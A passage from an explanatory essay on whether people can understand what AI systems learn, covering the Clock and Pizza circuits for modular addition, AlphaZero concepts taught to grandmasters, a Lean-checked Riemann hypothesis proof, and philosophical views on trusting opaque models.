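give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Those are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is the angle for 3. Nothing has to subtract 12, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same direction.

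To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate angle C the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The right answer scores 1, the maximum for a cosine, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87. Adding a wave that turns five times as fast, at 150 degrees per hour, separates the right answer from those neighbours much better.

| Hours away from the right answer | Slow wave | Fast wave | Total |
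|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers, a single wave would give the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network used five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the input runs from 0 to 113. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

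### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed, which suggested that it was computing with waves. They then tested whether the weights carried out the trigonometric identities. The weights leading from the MLP's neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers projected the neurons' activations onto each pattern, the sine or cosine of the summed angle accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the result.

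Ablation supported this account. Removing the ten patterns from the activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73). Keeping only the ten patterns halved the original loss. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

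A circuit that outperforms the whole model can be a warning sign, but it is less worrying here because the task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could test the network on every pair it had not trained on.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track learning that was not visible in the network's accuracy. The network soon got its training examples right, but it failed on new pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy rose sharply, a delayed jump called grokking. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies, and again without them, and found that the rotation method had been growing since about pass 1,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

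According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. But they usually derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final frequencies first, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Other networks, other methods

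Zhong and colleagues (2023) later found that similar networks can do the same sum differently. They called the method above the Clock and the other method the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of the midpoint. For 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees, and doubling that gives 450, or 90 degrees again. For 2 and 8, which are opposite, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. Each frequency in a Pizza network is therefore more useful for some pairs than for others, depending on how far apart the inputs are.

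Because of that dependence, researchers can distinguish the methods by holding the difference between the inputs fixed and measuring how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that 85 per cent remained in a Clock network and 17 per cent in a Pizza network. At least 97.6 per cent remained in all of the 2026 paper's own networks, which were trained with several learning rules.

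The same paper shows why a good fit to a formula can mislead. The Clock's formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial scores made with the Pizza method, so someone who tried only that formula might have concluded that the scores came from the Clock. To identify the method, researchers need a measurement that gives different results for the two.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews more ways in which learned solutions vary. Changing the training settings can change which method a network learns, and one network can use both at once. Simple one-layer MLPs use many more frequencies than one-layer transformers do. Networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) learned a method based on sorting the permutations into groups. The paper argues, however, that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies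 the different ways of doing modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the Clock in a network that reads its inputs one after another, so the method is not unique to one transformer.

The network used identities found in school textbooks, which was surprising because its task seems to call for something simpler. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the solution because they already knew the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. Even so, analysing a network with only one layer took a lot of manual work. A solution built from ideas that nobody has yet would be harder to recognise.

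### Looking for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero may contain chess ideas that people don't know, since it learned without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find such ideas and teach them to people. Probing could not find them, because researchers can only probe for a concept that somebody has already named.

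For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, using as few activations as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept, meaning a goal that AlphaZero's play might serve over several moves. They used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, hoping to find ideas it had learned only near the end of training.

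To test whether a candidate concept was useful, the researchers tried teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving that concept. The earlier version practised on some of these positions and then took a test on others. It learned faster this way than when it practised the same way on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

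The remaining candidates also had to be new. The researchers tried to rebuild each candidate direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on human games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both tests.

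The novelty test is the weaker one. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents two collections of games, so it can show that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play, but a strong player might already know the idea and seldom get to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a chess idea is new is partly subjective.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

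| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-number changes that fits these results gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

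A bigger problem is that the paper describes no comparison group of grandmasters. The researchers compared their AI students' training with practice on random positions, but reported no equivalent comparison for people. The grandmasters may have learned only that the natural move was probably wrong, and so looked for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. Researchers could check this by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before everyone takes the same final test.

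In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's pawn had advanced to h6, which weakened the king's defence. In one continuation, White could then give up a queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together, and have the better position. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

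A person can follow every step of that explanation, and players have long known about provoking weaknesses. But the grandmasters found it unnatural to use the idea in that position and for that purpose. It is much less clear what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only loosely, as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that the common element may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

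The study therefore supports the view that the grandmasters gained a modest understanding, since they explained individual plans in their comments and applied something they had learned to new positions. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, reports that it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was. The method may also be hard to use outside chess, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

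Later layers may be especially difficult to translate into human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may represent the same concepts in a more complicated form, or they may represent something people have no words for.

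### Proofs that nobody has read

People can at least play out a surprising chess move to see what happens, but in mathematics a computer can establish that a result is right even when no person has followed the argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

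A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can confirm that each follows from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Someone relying on the result needs to trust the checker and make sure that the final statement is the one mathematicians meant, but doesn't need to trust Claude or follow the argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the code the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a joint statement from two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

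Having this proof is much like having the weights of a large network. Everyone has access to the whole proof, and a computer can trace every step, but nobody has a short description of how it works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written version is about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary.

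Mathematicians can use the theorem anyway. They have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and these now hold outright. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge's work also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on a hypothesis of this broader kind. Users of the test can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about the 17 million lines.

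Some critics think a proof should do more than establish that a theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. They appeal to what mathematicians value in proofs, which often contain methods that help with other problems. But they also point out that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The Lean code is more reliable than most published arguments as evidence that a theorem is true. It is reasonable to say that the hypothesis has been proved and that mathematicians still can't explain why it is true.

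In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that the profession should put less emphasis on rewarding the first person to prove something and more on rewarding "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying. The aim is for each result to be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares mathematics to astronomy. Mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, but they may increasingly study what another instrument has found.

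STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made understanding a separate requirement for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, described in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, everyone may use AI, but each author is limited to five submissions, submissions are published with their authors' names, and an author must explain the work in a video. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

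STOC could therefore turn away a correct and important result. Its organisers defend the rule on the grounds that a conference is also a meeting place, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker cannot answer basic questions. A recorded talk tests this imperfectly, since authors can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt. The limit on submissions did not prevent a surge either. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect.

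### Whether reliability is enough

Mario Krenn, who led the search for gravitational-wave detectors, thinks physics will probably soon have computer solutions that physicists cannot understand, Newsroom America reports. Krenn calls this unacceptable, even if the solutions work, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

A practical argument also supports this position. Once physicists understood what the extra mirror in the detector designs does, they could apply the trick to layouts the search had never tried. Nobody understood Thompson's evolved circuit in that way, so the only way to learn whether it would work on another part of the chip was to move it there.

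Krenn and Champion (2026) argue that when a machine answers a question people cannot, its solution must contain ideas people can learn from. That seems too strong, because a search may succeed by accumulating many small adjustments with no common principle, just as a network may store facts that don't compress. People can find out whether a solution contains such ideas only by trying to understand it.

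Malone's *AI's black box problem* quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Machine learning helped physicists identify the Higgs boson, a particle that theory had predicted. Without machine learning, they would have needed between 15 and 125 per cent more data to reach the same sensitivity. They did not have to understand every detail of the classifier, because they could test it on simulated collisions and they understood the particle they were looking for.

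These positions conflict less than they seem to. In the Higgs search, an opaque tool helped physicists test a theory they understood. Krenn worries about cases in which the answer itself is opaque, so nobody knows what it implies about nature. Sutherland's standard is a good one for instruments, but even if an opaque answer were reproducible, physicists would still lack the theory they wanted.

*Grounds for Trust* (2018), by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is a general defence of relying on opaque methods. It discusses computer simulations that are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, meaning that no person could follow all the relevant steps. We trust memory and eyesight because they usually give true beliefs, although few of us could explain how they work. Durán and Formanek argue that a simulation can justify belief in the same way, and they name four kinds of evidence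 for its reliability: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Lean proofs fit this account well because the checker covers every step, so the theorem has no untested cases. Learned networks fit it less well. If a network succeeds on 3,000 cases in a row, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000, but only for cases drawn from the same mix. KataGo played successfully for years, but hardly any of its games included the ring positions that attackers later used to beat it. Programmers can also check a simulation's code against its equations, whereas nobody writes down beforehand what a network should compute inside. Defenders of reliability can reply that deliberate attacks also test reliability, and that such a test, not an explanation,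 exposed KataGo's weakness.

Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the inside of the model. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that even an opaque model can help us understand something in the world if enough evidence connects the two. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, for example, so a network that identifies the disease from photographs can add to what they understand. Another network, opaque in the same way, was supposed to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There is little evidence that it detects anything except differences in how people present themselves, so its link uncertainty is higher.

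This is a useful corrective, because even a perfectly transparent model can mislead people about the world, as Lipton's flu model does. But the link between a model and the world can depend on what happens inside the model. A skin-cancer network, for example, might respond partly to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. Researchers would have to discover this by inspecting the network or by editing the rulers out of the photographs. Until they did, general medical knowledge would make the link look better than it was.

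A further limit is that people can have good evidence that a model is about the right subject without understanding what it has learned. AlphaZero's moves follow the real rules of chess, so there is hardly any doubt about how its games relate to the subject. Grandmasters still had to study its plans, and they understood them only in part.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by building models that people can understand from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that was right everywhere would be the model itself, and that people whose liberty depends on a prediction should not have to rely on such an explanation. Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a person will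 be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used by American courts that has a secret formula and can use more than 130 factors.

Rudin also expects that such simple models often exist, because when many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. In this respect, it helps that behaviour does not determine parameters. The argument is strongest for tabular data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. Nobody has found a short list of rules that plays Go or writes like a language model. OpenAI's sparse transformers are easier to interpret but need far more computation, and Stockfish became stronger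 when its developers stopped using named terms.

Krenn's earlier work on quantum-optics experiments suggests that a model limited to what people understand can still surprise them. A program called MELVIN found experiments that nobody had thought of, but the physicists needed days or weeks to understand its designs. Its successor, THESEUS, represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes the unnecessary lines. According to Scientific American, it is orders of magnitude faster than MELVIN, and the team can understand its output almost immediately. Krenn's group had restricted how the program could represent its solutions, and it still found new ones. That was possible because physicists had a compact language for such experiments, which nobody yet has for most of what a language model does.
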